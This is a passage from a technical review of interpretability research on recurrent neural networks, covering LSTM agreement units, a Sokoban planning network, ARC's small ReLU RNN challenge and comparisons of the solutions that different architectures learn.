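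Lakretz and colleagues set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and tested whether the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, which guessing would achieve 50 per cent of the time. Two units in the second layer were exceptionally important, unit 988 for singular subjects and unit 776 for plural ones.

| Beginning of the sentence | Unit silenced | Accuracy before, % | Accuracy after, % |
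|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the cars | 988 | 87.2 | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car | 776 | 92.0 | 48.0 |
| The boy near the cars kindly | 988 | 91.2 | 54.0 |
| The boys near the car kindly | 776 | 99.2 | 63.7 |
| Natural sentences of mixed types | 776 | 93.9 | 75.3 |

The researchers then worked out how an LSTM's gates could store the subject's number and compared this scheme with the real gates. With idealised values, the singular unit would behave as follows:

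| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Memory cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| near | 1 | 0 | any value | −1 |
| the | 1 | 0 | any value | −1 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | any value | −1 |

At "boy", the forget gate clears the cell and the input gate lets the new value in. Over the next three words, the forget gate preserves that value and the input gate stays closed, so "cars" does not affect it. The output gate opens just before the verb. The unit's readout weights to singular verbs are negative, so a negative value raises the probability of "greets". If the subject is plural, the input gate stays closed and the cell holds zero. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects.

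The real gates followed this scheme closely, except that the input gate was still partly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number.

To find what controls the gates, the researchers searched for units whose activity predicted how deeply each word was embedded in the grammar of its sentence. One such unit, 1150, became active at the subject, stayed active until the verb and then dropped sharply, even when another verb came between the two. Its weights to the forget gates of both number units were exceptionally positive, and its weights to their input gates were exceptionally negative. The number units therefore tend to keep their values and block new ones while unit 1150 is active.

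The evidence for this link comes from the weights and the timing. Lakretz and colleagues silenced the syntax units as a group, which worsened agreement across an intervening noun, but they did not report cutting unit 1150's connections to the gates. When they silenced units one at a time, only 776 and 988 consistently reduced performance on the hard sentences to about chance. Other signals must therefore help control the gates when unit 1150 is missing.

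The account covers only one grammatical task, agreement, and leaves out much of how the network handles it. Silencing one unit did not impair short sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", because other units also encode number. The researchers identified ten short-range units that encode the number of the most recent noun, so "cars" overwrites "boy" in them. The two long-range units almost always held the correct number, even when the network chose the wrong verb. The researchers could not predict when these errors would occur. Interference from the short-range units might explain them, but they left that question to future work.

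### A network that plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues designed an LSTM-based network that plays the game well. It learns from rewards and contains no built-in model of the rules.

The network is convolutional. Its state is a stack of grids called channels, each with one number for every square of the board. Small blocks of weights called kernels compute a square's new values from the old values on that square and its neighbours, and the network uses the same kernels across the whole board. It has three LSTM layers, each with 32 channels in its hidden state, and runs through them three times before every move. On a 10 × 10 board the hidden state contains 9,600 numbers, but an analyst only needs to interpret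 96 channels.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in one such network by training probes, which are linear classifiers, on its internal values. For each square, the probes predicted whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Probes given only the values at that square did almost as well as probes also given those at the surrounding squares. The decoded plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and improved when the network had extra time before its first move.

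They then added the probes' directions to the network's state to make it choose a longer route. On specially built levels, this redirected the player in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on the layer, and a box in 56 to 81 per cent. Random directions of similar size succeeded in at most 34 per cent. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied a network of the same design with 1.29 million parameters and predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy.

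Probes show that a plan is present but not how the weights construct it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found they could read the plan without a probe. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high value on a square means a box there will go right. They inspected all 96 channels and classified 59 as path channels, which store the future movements of boxes or the player. Some store moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others store later ones. Of the other 37, 16 mark objects or select the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

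To test this classification, they stopped groups of channels from carrying information between steps. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent for the path channels, 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels and 41.3 per cent for a random set of 37 path channels. They also edited channels to make the network take a different action, which worked in 86.3 per cent of cases with the box channels, compared with 82.5 per cent for the best earlier probe.

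### How the kernels build and revise a plan

The network starts a plan by activating path channels near the boxes, the player and the targets. Plan extension kernels then copy these values to neighbouring squares. Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and the target is square 6. With idealised values, the channel for pushing right fills up like this:

| Stage | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
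|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After one update | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After two updates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One kernel extends the path forwards from the box and another extends it backwards from the target. Other kernels pass activity between channels for different directions, which lets the path turn a corner. These turning kernels have smaller weights, so the path tends to continue straight. Negative signals at walls and targets stop the path from growing too far.

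The same kernels also let the network abandon a bad path. A wall produces a negative value, which the kernels spread back along the squares leading to it. In one level that Taufeeque and colleagues examined, a path growing back from the target took the straight branch at a fork and ran into a wall. The negative values weakened this branch until the other one became dominant and connected with the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it.

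They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels where part of a plan had faded sharply next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases for the long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent for the short-term ones. The researchers point out that negative values in short-term channels also have other uses, such as choosing between directions.

If two routes are possible, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square. In a level with two equally good routes, the one with slightly stronger activation soon eliminated the other. Both remained active when the researchers removed the kernels that connect the competing channels.

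If the network works this way, it should choose the path that connects first, even if another is shorter. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two unfinished plans, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each plan was missing two squares, the network chose the longer path, whose signal was stronger when it arrived. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, the network chose the shorter path.

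They also used the explanation to correct a failure on boards much larger than those used in training, where long plans faded before they connected. Multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve one type of maze up to 25 × 25. It had previously failed on any larger than 15 × 15. For boards of other sizes, the researchers had to replace the network's final layers with a simpler readout. Larger multipliers could make the plans chaotic. The path channels and the extension and selection kernels also appeared in four more networks trained from different random starts.

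This is a mechanism for much of the network's planning, and the interventions support each main part of it. But Taufeeque and colleagues call their account partial. It doesn't explain when the network switches from one box to another and back, or why moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle sometimes leads to a worse plan. The account therefore can't predict many of the network's choices, including some of its mistakes.

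### How much the board layout helped

The convolutional layout helped the analysts because every value belongs to a square, so they could compare each channel with where the boxes later went. A kernel that copies values one square to the right is easy to recognise as a move to the right. In a standard LSTM, units have no positions, and a weight between units 1150 and 988 has no such visible meaning.

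Even so, the channels were often shifted by a square or two from the real board, and the researchers had to estimate each shift before they could line them up. The first two layers, which process the picture, contain no nonlinearity, so Taufeeque and colleagues could combine them with the next layer's input weights into a single kernel. Successive steps of an ISAN combine for the same reason.

The game also suits this layout because a push affects only nearby squares. The researchers warn that an LSTM without a spatial layout might learn a different algorithm. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) extends the probing method to four more recurrent networks, but all four are convolutional LSTMs that play Sokoban, so it doesn't test that possibility.

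### Gates as constants and switches

The gates in the modular addition cell were easy to analyse because constants could replace them. The same simplification partly works in the Sokoban network. Replacing its forget gates with their average values at the start of each step reduced performance by only 2.66 per cent, compared with 21.28 per cent for the memory cells. The network mostly carries its plan through the hidden state, so an analyst can often ignore the LSTM's separate memory. Unlike a standard LSTM, the network uses tanh in its output gate, so the gate's values can be negative.

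The number units do use their memory cells, but their forget and input gates are nearly fully open or closed at the important words, so the products in the LSTM equations reduce to keeping a value or replacing it. *The RNN Homunculus* (2026) warns that an LSTM's average forget-gate value does not determine whether its state survives, because the input gate and candidate can still change the cell.

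Some gates in the Sokoban network also act as switches. Suppose one box has to move right from a square and another box later has to move down from the same square. A long-term channel stores the later move, while the channel for the earlier move keeps an input gate closed. Once the first box has moved, that gate opens and the later move enters the short-term plan.

Most of the Sokoban network's gating is harder to simplify. Replacing its input gates, candidates or output gates with their averages left it unable to solve any level, so a complete explanation would have to include the products between these components. Taufeeque and colleagues identified the extension kernels by averaging the weights that lead to all four components of the cell. The averaged weights show where a plan will spread but not the exact values the gates will produce.

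## Tiny ReLU networks that resist full explanation

Gates were part of the reason the account of the Sokoban network left many of its choices unexplained, but even a network with no gates and only a few hundred weights can be hard to explain completely. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of RNNs and transformers trained on small algorithmic tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands is an RNN with 32 parameters. Its researchers put substantial effort into fully explaining an RNN with 432 parameters, but failed.

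### What ARC counts as an explanation

For ARC, explaining why a trained network performs well means estimating its performance from its weights. The estimate is mechanistic if we deduce it from the network's structure. The 75 per cent accuracy we derived earlier for a one-unit network is a mechanistic estimate, but one obtained by running the network on random inputs is not.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how strict this distinction is. Suppose we estimate from a rough argument that a network's average output is 0, and an algorithm then runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic algorithm may use those results only for the hundred inputs it has checked, and must keep the estimate of 0 for the others until there is a structural reason to change it.

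A mechanistic estimate can also be very bad. For example, without looking at any weights, an analyst could estimate that a network choosing between ten positions is right 10 per cent of the time. ARC therefore judges estimates in two ways.

One compares its error with the computing it needs. If a network's accuracy is p, the typical error after N random runs is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For the 432-parameter network, 10,000 runs would give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points and take roughly 29 million multiplications. A mechanistic method matches sampling if it gets as close with the same amount of computing. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC adds noise to the weights and averages the squared error over many altered networks. ARC conjectures that, given suitable advice about a network's structure, some mechanistic method always does at least as well as sampling.

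The other, surprise accounting, measures how much of the network's behavior still looks like coincidence. An event with probability p carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a correctly guessed coin toss carries one bit. The total is the surprise in the explanation itself plus whatever surprise remains once we have it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) works through a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and always outputs TRUE:

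| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The bottom half is the exact negation of the top half | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs is equally likely to give TRUE or FALSE. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so noticing an OR gate reduces the surprise per input to $\log_2(4/3)$, or 0.415 bits. The explanation in the last row takes 23 yes-or-no checks on the gates and reduces the surprise to zero, because "X or not X" is always true.

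ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. The circuit's designer drew the top half at random, then copied and negated it, so there was no further pattern to find. Nobody knows the exact number of bits for a trained network, but it can't exceed the number needed to store the weights.

### Two numbers and ten weights

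The three RNNs that ARC describes in detail all read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest. Their update and readout are

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_{t-1} + u\,x_t),\qquad l = V h_n,$$

where n is the length of the list and the hidden state starts at zero. There are no gates and no added constants. The inputs are independent random numbers from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

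In a list of two, the second largest is simply the smaller. ARC gives weights that solve this case perfectly:

$$u=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

When the inputs are 3 and then 1, the hidden state goes from (3, 0) to (0, 2). The logits are (−2, 2), so the network picks the second position. For any two numbers, the logits are $(x_2-x_1,\ x_1-x_2)$, so the network always picks the position of the smaller number.

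The trained network also has ten weights, but it gets about one in 13,000 lists wrong. To explain this, ARC first rescaled each unit so that its input weight became 1 or −1. Rescaling by a positive number c doesn't change the network's output, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). The ten weights then have the same signs as in the perfect network, though not the same sizes.

The possible pairs $(x_1, x_2)$ form a plane, which the network's ReLUs cut into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the second logit minus the first is $a x_1 - b x_2$ for some positive $a$ and $b$. In four wedges, checking which of $a$ and $b$ is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. The other two contain the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the correct answer changes. There $a$ and $b$ agree to about one part in 2,048, so the network changes its answer along a very slightly tilted line. It is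 wrong in the two thin slices between that line and $x_1 = x_2$, which together take up one part in 2π × 2,048 of the full circle, or about 1 in 13,000. Random inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so this is also the error rate, which is very close to the one ARC measured.

Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to get this close. ARC's explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise: 14 for the signs of the weights and whether each recurrent weight's magnitude exceeds 1, 4 for the comparisons in the four easy wedges, and 11 for each of the two near-equalities. ARC considers this a plausible match for the optimisation, since training probably had to make those coefficients almost equal, but it didn't measure the optimisation. Still, an explanation that predicts an error this rare from ten weights meets a reasonable standard for a full account.

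### Three numbers and 32 weights

The next network has four units, reads three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Its ReLUs have up to 4,096 (2^12) patterns of active and inactive states, and ARC no longer regards checking them one by one as an adequate explanation. ARC's researchers found approximate symmetries in the weights, which reduce the number of separate checks.

The researchers produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, using different symmetries and different amounts of computing. Both were roughly as efficient as sampling. It is less clear how well they do on surprise accounting, so the network is described as "more or less" understood. But the analysis let the researchers write down weights for an improved network with an accuracy of 99.99 per cent.

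### How the 432-parameter network tracks a maximum

The third network has 16 units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Its units could have up to 2^160 on/off patterns across the ten steps. Checking the regions one by one would involve far more surprise than the 13,824 bits needed to store its weights at 32 bits each, so it wouldn't count as full understanding even if a computer could finish. ARC instead looked for meaningful quantities in the hidden state.

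After rescaling, two units, which ARC numbers 2 and 4, receive almost nothing from the other fourteen. Rounding their weights to whole numbers and writing p for unit 2 and q for unit 4 gives

$$p_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(p_{t-1}+q_{t-1}),\qquad q_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - p_{t-1} - q_{t-1}).$$

The identity that explains them is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) = \max(a,b) - b.$$

If a is larger, both sides equal a − b, and otherwise both are zero. Now let $m_t = p_t + q_t$. Since $m_{t-1}$ is never negative, unit 2 simply copies it, so $p_t = m_{t-1}$. By the identity, $q_t = \max(x_t, m_{t-1}) - m_{t-1}$. Adding the two gives

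$$m_t = \max(x_t,\ m_{t-1}).$$

The sum of the two units is therefore the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Unit 2 holds the previous maximum and unit 4 holds the amount by which the newest number beats it:

| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

Three more units build on this pair. Unit 7 receives the maximum so far and subtracts the newest number, which gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(m_{t-1} - x_t) = m_t - x_t$. Unit 6 does the same with unit 2 alone. Unit 2 is one step behind, so unit 6 holds the maximum of all the numbers except the one before the newest, again minus the newest. Unit 1 combines the other four to leave out the number that came two places before the newest.

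These leave-one-out maxima help find the second-largest number. If the list is 5, 9, 7, 1, leaving out the 5, the 7 or the 1 gives a maximum of 9, but leaving out the 9 gives 7. The one maximum that differs shows the position of the largest number, and its value is the second largest. ARC used this idea to write weights by hand for a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99 per cent of the time.

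### Where the explanation stopped

The hand-built network has 22 units and the trained one has 16, so the trained network can't contain all of the hand-built one. ARC could not match most of the trained units to anything in the hand-built version. Units 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 could be interpreted because most of their incoming weights are close to zero. Most of the other eleven are densely connected, so no small group can be isolated and explained first.

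Rounding the weights also introduces errors. Suppose the two weights into unit 2 were 1.02 instead of 1, and the first number was 2. By the ninth step the stored maximum would have grown to 2.34, so the network would not register a tenth number of 2.2 as a new maximum. ARC did not account for such errors, which matter more for units that depend on several others, so its analysis gives no good estimate of the network's accuracy.

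ARC expects that a solution would have to combine features such as the running maximum with the use of symmetries, which worked on the smaller networks, and would have to rely mostly on an algorithm. It has posed an open challenge to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically, as efficiently as sampling does, and would regard success as a major breakthrough.

### What readers of the challenge found

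One reader, in the discussion of *AlgZoo*, studied units 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found a formula for the signal that each receives through the recurrent matrix:

$$a(\delta)\,M + b(\delta)\,\max(S, 0).$$

M is the largest number so far, S is the second largest, and δ is the number of steps since the largest arrived. Each unit has its own coefficients a and b. ARC's idealised unit 6 fits this pattern. It leaves out the newest number, so it receives S if the largest number has just arrived and M otherwise.

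The formula accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variance overall (R² = 0.992), but nearer 95 per cent on some subsets of the data. Even the overall fit leaves a typical error of about 9 per cent of the signal's standard deviation, which could easily change the answer when the second and third largest numbers are close. The reader had fitted the formula to observed activity, only partly worked out how the weights produce it, and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

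A second reader, Martin Keane, studied the whole network. Silencing almost any unit reduced accuracy sharply, so an analyst can't dismiss the difficult units as unimportant. He found that the hidden state moves along a spiral with each step, and that the readout converts the angle into a position. A smaller offset, about a quarter of the size, indicates whether the largest number comes before or after the second largest.

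Keane also found that the pattern of active ReLUs becomes quite stable after a large input. He could therefore combine the remaining steps into a single matrix for each pair of positions the top two numbers can occupy, much as the steps of an ISAN combine. Only two or three dimensions of the result had much effect on the logits.

But his simplification removes the errors, which a full account has to predict. When he set every input except the largest two to zero, accuracy rose to 100 per cent, so the 4.7 per cent of errors must come from the other eight inputs. Someone replied in the discussion that he seemed to be getting close, and asked him to turn the argument into an estimate of the accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

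### Progress on untrained networks

ARC has since beaten sampling on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no recurrence and pass an input through their layers once. Its method, described in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), starts with the statistics of the random inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. On ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

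The method depends on these networks' random weights. It tracks only the simplest departures from a bell curve, but training can make more complicated ones important. ARC suspects that some form of advice, updated throughout training, could specify which departures to track, but it has not yet shown how.

Depth is also a problem. ARC ran a public contest on random MLPs with 32 layers of 256 units. *Predicting a network without running*, written by the entrant jamesrahenry in August 2026, reported that sampling methods still led the first phase. Another team had calculated that even a perfect version of the standard formula method would have placed only about fifth. In jamesrahenry's own tests, formulas stayed ahead of sampling up to about 24 layers at a width of 64, and beyond 48 layers at a width of 1,024. Greater width evidently helps the formula methods, but the 432-parameter RNN is only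 16 units wide and, unlike the contest's random networks, is trained.

### Does a full account have to predict accuracy?

ARC's main reason for its standard is rare failures. Suppose a network does something catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. An analyst who knows this structure can multiply the probabilities to get 10^−18, while sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find a single case. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* also recommends the standard because it gives researchers a definite target, unlike catchier aims such as the "complete reverse-engineering" of networks.

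It is less demanding than a proof, which has to allow for the worst possible interaction between all the parts of a network. ARC considers such proofs hopeless for large networks. Its estimates assume that parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection, just as a mathematician might guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros without being able to prove it.

Many researchers would still accept less than a full explanation. The Sokoban researchers' partial account was enough to make their network solve larger mazes, which would count as a success under Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding. Measuring the 432-parameter network's accuracy takes about a second, so knowing how it tracks a maximum is arguably more interesting than knowing how accurate it is. ARC itself says partial success could have practical benefits.

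A convincing account of part of a network's mechanism can still fail to explain how well the network performs. ARC can derive what five of the sixteen units do, but the derivation doesn't imply an accuracy of 95.3 per cent rather than 85 or 99. In the modular addition networks discussed earlier, knowing the frequencies and phases was even less useful for estimating accuracy.

Writing the weights by hand is another possible test. *Challenge hand coding weights for efficient sequence* calls for weights that match a trained toy model, produced by any method except gradient descent. ARC's hand-built networks are more accurate than the trained ones, but the largest also needs more units. They prove that ARC knows a way to do the task, but the trained network may do it differently.

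Trained networks may not have compact descriptions at all. In 2019, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording pointed out that the code for building and training a network can be very short, while the trained weights hold what it learned from a huge number of examples. They thought a network might be easier to understand through the code that produced it than through its weights.

ARC replies that an explanation doesn't have to be compact. It could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, provided that an algorithm can use it to make predictions. Under surprise accounting, even a lookup table is acceptable if the network has merely memorised facts and no explanation has lower surprise. This answers the objection but changes the goal, because such an explanation might predict every error without helping people understand how the network works. ARC accepts this, and says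 that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for its approach.

It is also uncertain whether anyone can find these explanations. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director thinks it very likely that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, because mathematicians and physicists have almost always found one eventually. He thinks there is a less than even chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. A critic in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* doubts that enough of an automatic search would go toward a dangerous tendency that has no effect on ordinary performance.

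The 432-parameter network doesn't settle the matter. Its task takes one line to state, which makes it a favourable case for a short description, but its dense connections suggest that it may not have one. Few people have looked for one, though, and Keane's spiral is already simpler than the weights it came from.

### Gates were not the only obstacle

These networks have no gates, no products of changing signals and no curved functions, but that was not enough to make a 16-unit network fully explainable. They still have a ReLU on every unit and dense weights that they apply again at every step. The ISAN that Foerster and colleagues fully traced was larger, with 35 units, but bracket counting has an exact solution with a fixed number of states, whereas comparing real numbers does not. An ISAN can't attempt the second-largest task in this form because the inputs are not symbols.

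Designs with few ReLU units offer a compromise. With two ReLUs, a network reading ten numbers would have at most 2^20 patterns instead of 2^160. Computing the running maximum would need only one ReLU, because the sum entering unit 2 is never negative, so that unit's ReLU has no effect. ARC did not try such a design, so it is unknown whether one could learn the whole task and, if it did, whether it would be easier to explain.

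Recurrence itself may make networks harder to explain. ARC expects random RNNs to be much harder to analyse than random MLPs, because an RNN uses the same weights at every step. Reusing weights can produce elaborate structure by chance, which would be far less likely in an MLP, where each layer has its own weights.

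## The same tasks learned by different recurrent architectures

The bracket-counting ISAN, the Sokoban LSTM and ARC's ReLU networks differed in both architecture and task, so we can't tell which difference made one easier to explain than another. A more direct test is to compare different architectures on the same task.

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, ran this test on 2,880 networks per task. They used plain RNNs, UGRNNs, GRUs and LSTMs, each with ReLU or tanh outside the gates. The networks had 64, 128 or 256 units and one of four penalties on large weights, which made 96 configurations. The researchers tuned the training settings for each configuration and then trained it from 30 random starts.

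They used three tasks from neuroscience. The first, described earlier, is to remember the last signal on each of three channels. The second is to receive a number and produce a sine wave of the matching frequency. The third, also described earlier, is to add up whichever of two noisy signals the context selects. Nearly all the networks learned their tasks well, but LSTMs with ReLU failed to learn the sine wave, so the researchers left them out of that comparison.

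### Geometry and topology

The geometry of a network's activity is the arrangement of its hidden states in space. The researchers use "topology" to cover which fixed points exist, which are stable, and which ones the state can move between.

Suppose two networks each store a setting that can be low, medium or high. In the first, the three stable states lie on a straight line, at −1, 0 and 1. In the second, they lie on an arc, at (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both networks have an unstable fixed point between low and medium and another between medium and high. The geometry differs, because stretching or rotating the line can't bend it into the arc. But the topology is the same, because in both networks a small random push away from the unstable point between low and medium leads to each of those states about half the time.

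To compare geometry, Maheswaranathan's team used SVCCA, which keeps the directions that account for most of the variance in each network's activity, then finds the linear combinations of them that correlate most strongly between the two networks. To compare topology, they drew a graph for each network by starting it 100 times from just beside each fixed point and recording where it ended up.

The one-unit memory introduced earlier, with fixed points at −0.859, 0 and 0.859, shows what such a graph looks like for the first task. Three independent copies can store three bits. Each copy has three fixed points, so together they have 27. Eight of these are stable, one for each combination of bits, and the other 19 have at least one copy at zero. The trained networks also had eight stable states, in the cube arrangement described earlier for a GRU.

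| Task | Shared by most networks | Varied with architecture or activation function |
|---|---|---|
| Three-channel memory | Eight stable fixed points and the routes to them | Geometry |
| Sine wave | One fixed point per frequency, with a slightly unstable oscillation around it | Geometry, and small differences in the oscillation's frequency |
| Adding up the selected signal | An approximate line attractor | Geometry, the number of slow modes, and the arrangement of fixed points (by activation function) |

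An explanation of a plain RNN's fixed points would therefore be a useful but incomplete starting point for reverse-engineering an LSTM on tasks like these. On the third task, the plain RNN stored the total along a single mode with an eigenvalue of 1. The gated networks stored it across many modes with eigenvalues near 1, so an analyst would have to track more directions.

The comparison of topologies also excluded the networks most likely to have learned a different solution to the memory task. The method needs networks with equal numbers of fixed points, so the researchers discarded those that differed from the most common number, which were under 10 per cent of the population.

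Similar geometry was an even less reliable sign of a shared computation. On the third task, SVCCA could rate a trained network as more similar to an untrained one, which can't do the task, than to a trained network with a different activation function.

### How an activation function can change the circuit

A shared topology doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism either. In the three-setting example, the network with the arc could output "medium" by checking whether the second coordinate is above 0.5. No single threshold can do this for the network with the straight line, because medium lies between the other two settings.

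Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, looked for differences of this kind in ungated networks of 100 units. The units were ReLU, sigmoid or tanh, with or without Dale's law, a rule from biology that makes each unit either excite all its targets or inhibit all of them. For each of these six network types and each of three tasks, they trained 100 networks and mainly analysed the best 50.

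In Tolmachev and Engel's main task, the network receives evidence about motion and colour, and a context cue indicates which of the two it should use to choose "left" or "right". The positions of the fixed points differed between architectures, and the tanh networks differed most from the others. To find out why, Tolmachev and Engel fitted a small circuit to each of the ten best networks of each type. The circuit had to reproduce both the network's main activity and its choices.

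The ReLU and sigmoid networks inhibited the units that carried the irrelevant evidence. The tanh networks instead pushed those units to the top of the tanh curve, where further input hardly changes their output. The context cue pushed the relevant units to the bottom of the curve, so the two groups cancelled each other out until relevant evidence arrived.

Two toy circuits show the consequences. The first computes ReLU(r) + ReLU(s − 2) and the second computes tanh(r − 3) + tanh(s + 3), where r is the relevant signal and s is the irrelevant one.

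| Signals | Output with inhibition | Output with saturation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Relevant signal of 2 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Irrelevant signal of 2 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Irrelevant signal of 10 | 8 | 0.005 |

An irrelevant signal of 2 has no effect on either circuit. A signal of 10 overcomes the inhibition in one circuit but can't push the saturated unit in the other any higher. The trained networks matched the predictions from the fitted circuits. When Tolmachev and Engel made the irrelevant evidence stronger than any used in training, it began to affect the choices of the ReLU and sigmoid networks but not those of the tanh networks.

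This prediction matters because each fitted circuit used the same activation function as its network, which could have biased the result. A ReLU circuit can't saturate at the top, so fitting one could never reveal a solution that depends on such saturation. The test on strong signals avoids this bias because it used the full networks. The shape of the activation function alone doesn't determine the solution, since sigmoid units can saturate too, yet the sigmoid networks learned to inhibit.

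The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Maheswaranathan's team also found that the fixed points on the integration task clustered by activation function. Tolmachev and Engel mainly object to treating a shared topology as proof of a shared solution. But they trained no gated networks, so their evidence is about activation functions, not gates.

### One architecture, several solutions

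Networks can also learn different solutions when only their random starting weights differ. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, show this first in a network with two tanh units and four weights. Its state starts at (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) at time 10. They trained it from 10,000 random sets of starting weights. Some networks settled near the target, some circled past it repeatedly, and some passed through it and faded to zero. Training checked the state only at time 10, so all three kinds of solution could score well.

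Turner and colleagues then trained 400 plain RNNs, with 20 to 50 units, on each of three timing and comparison tasks. In one, the network receives a "ready" pulse and later a "set" pulse, and must respond after a delay equal to the time between the pulses. To compare the solutions, they ran each network well beyond the length of a normal trial and reduced its behaviour to a small graph. They counted networks with the same graph as the same type.

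| Task | Number of common types | Share of the 400 networks, % |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an interval | 4 | 93 |
| Compare two intervals | 4 | 88 |
| Compare two pulses after a delay | 8 | 69 |

Some types of network make mistakes that others don't. One network trained to reproduce intervals started a countdown at the "ready" pulse, and the "set" pulse moved it to a different point in the same countdown. This works for the intervals it was trained on, which were 20 to 50 steps long. If "set" comes too late, the countdown finishes and the network responds before the pulse arrives. Another network kept the two waiting periods on separate paths and went into an endless cycle when left alone.

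Turner and colleagues repeated the interval task with GRUs and LSTMs. For each of these architectures, five types of solution accounted for 87 per cent of the networks. Some types appeared in all three architectures, but the most common type among the GRUs was rare or absent among the plain RNNs. Architecture therefore changed how likely each solution was but did not determine which one a particular network would learn.

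These results seem to contradict the 2019 study, which found one arrangement of fixed points for each task. Turner and colleagues suggest that the tasks explain the difference. The 2019 tasks require an informative output at every step, which restricts how the state can change during the task, while theirs require one only at the end. They also trained plain RNNs on the 2019 integration task. These networks all formed a line attractor, with only quantitative differences between them.

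Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) have since measured this variety, which they call solution degeneracy, in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained 3,400 RNNs on four tasks, with 50 random starts for each setting. Their standard network was a plain tanh RNN with 128 units. They compared the networks' weights, their dynamics, and their errors when a trial or delay lasted twice as long as in training.

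Adding channels to make a task harder made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike. Training networks to remember a pulse for longer had the same effect. Increasing network size made the solutions more alike in all three respects, as did training penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights.

The difference between weights and dynamics matters for reverse-engineering because an explanation in terms of fixed points may carry over from one trained network to the next, while a full account from the weights may have to be redone for each one. However, some of the variety in the weights may be only apparent. Huang and colleagues allowed for renumbering the units, but their measure as defined doesn't allow for flipping signs. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of everything that enters and leaves a tanh unit doesn't change what the network does.

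Standard training may also miss solutions that an architecture is capable of. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains networks one after another and penalises each for activity that a linear function could predict from the activity of the earlier ones. The later networks still solved the tasks, but they held information in patterns of activity that changed over time rather than in fixed points. Some did better than the usual solutions in difficult conditions unlike those in training.

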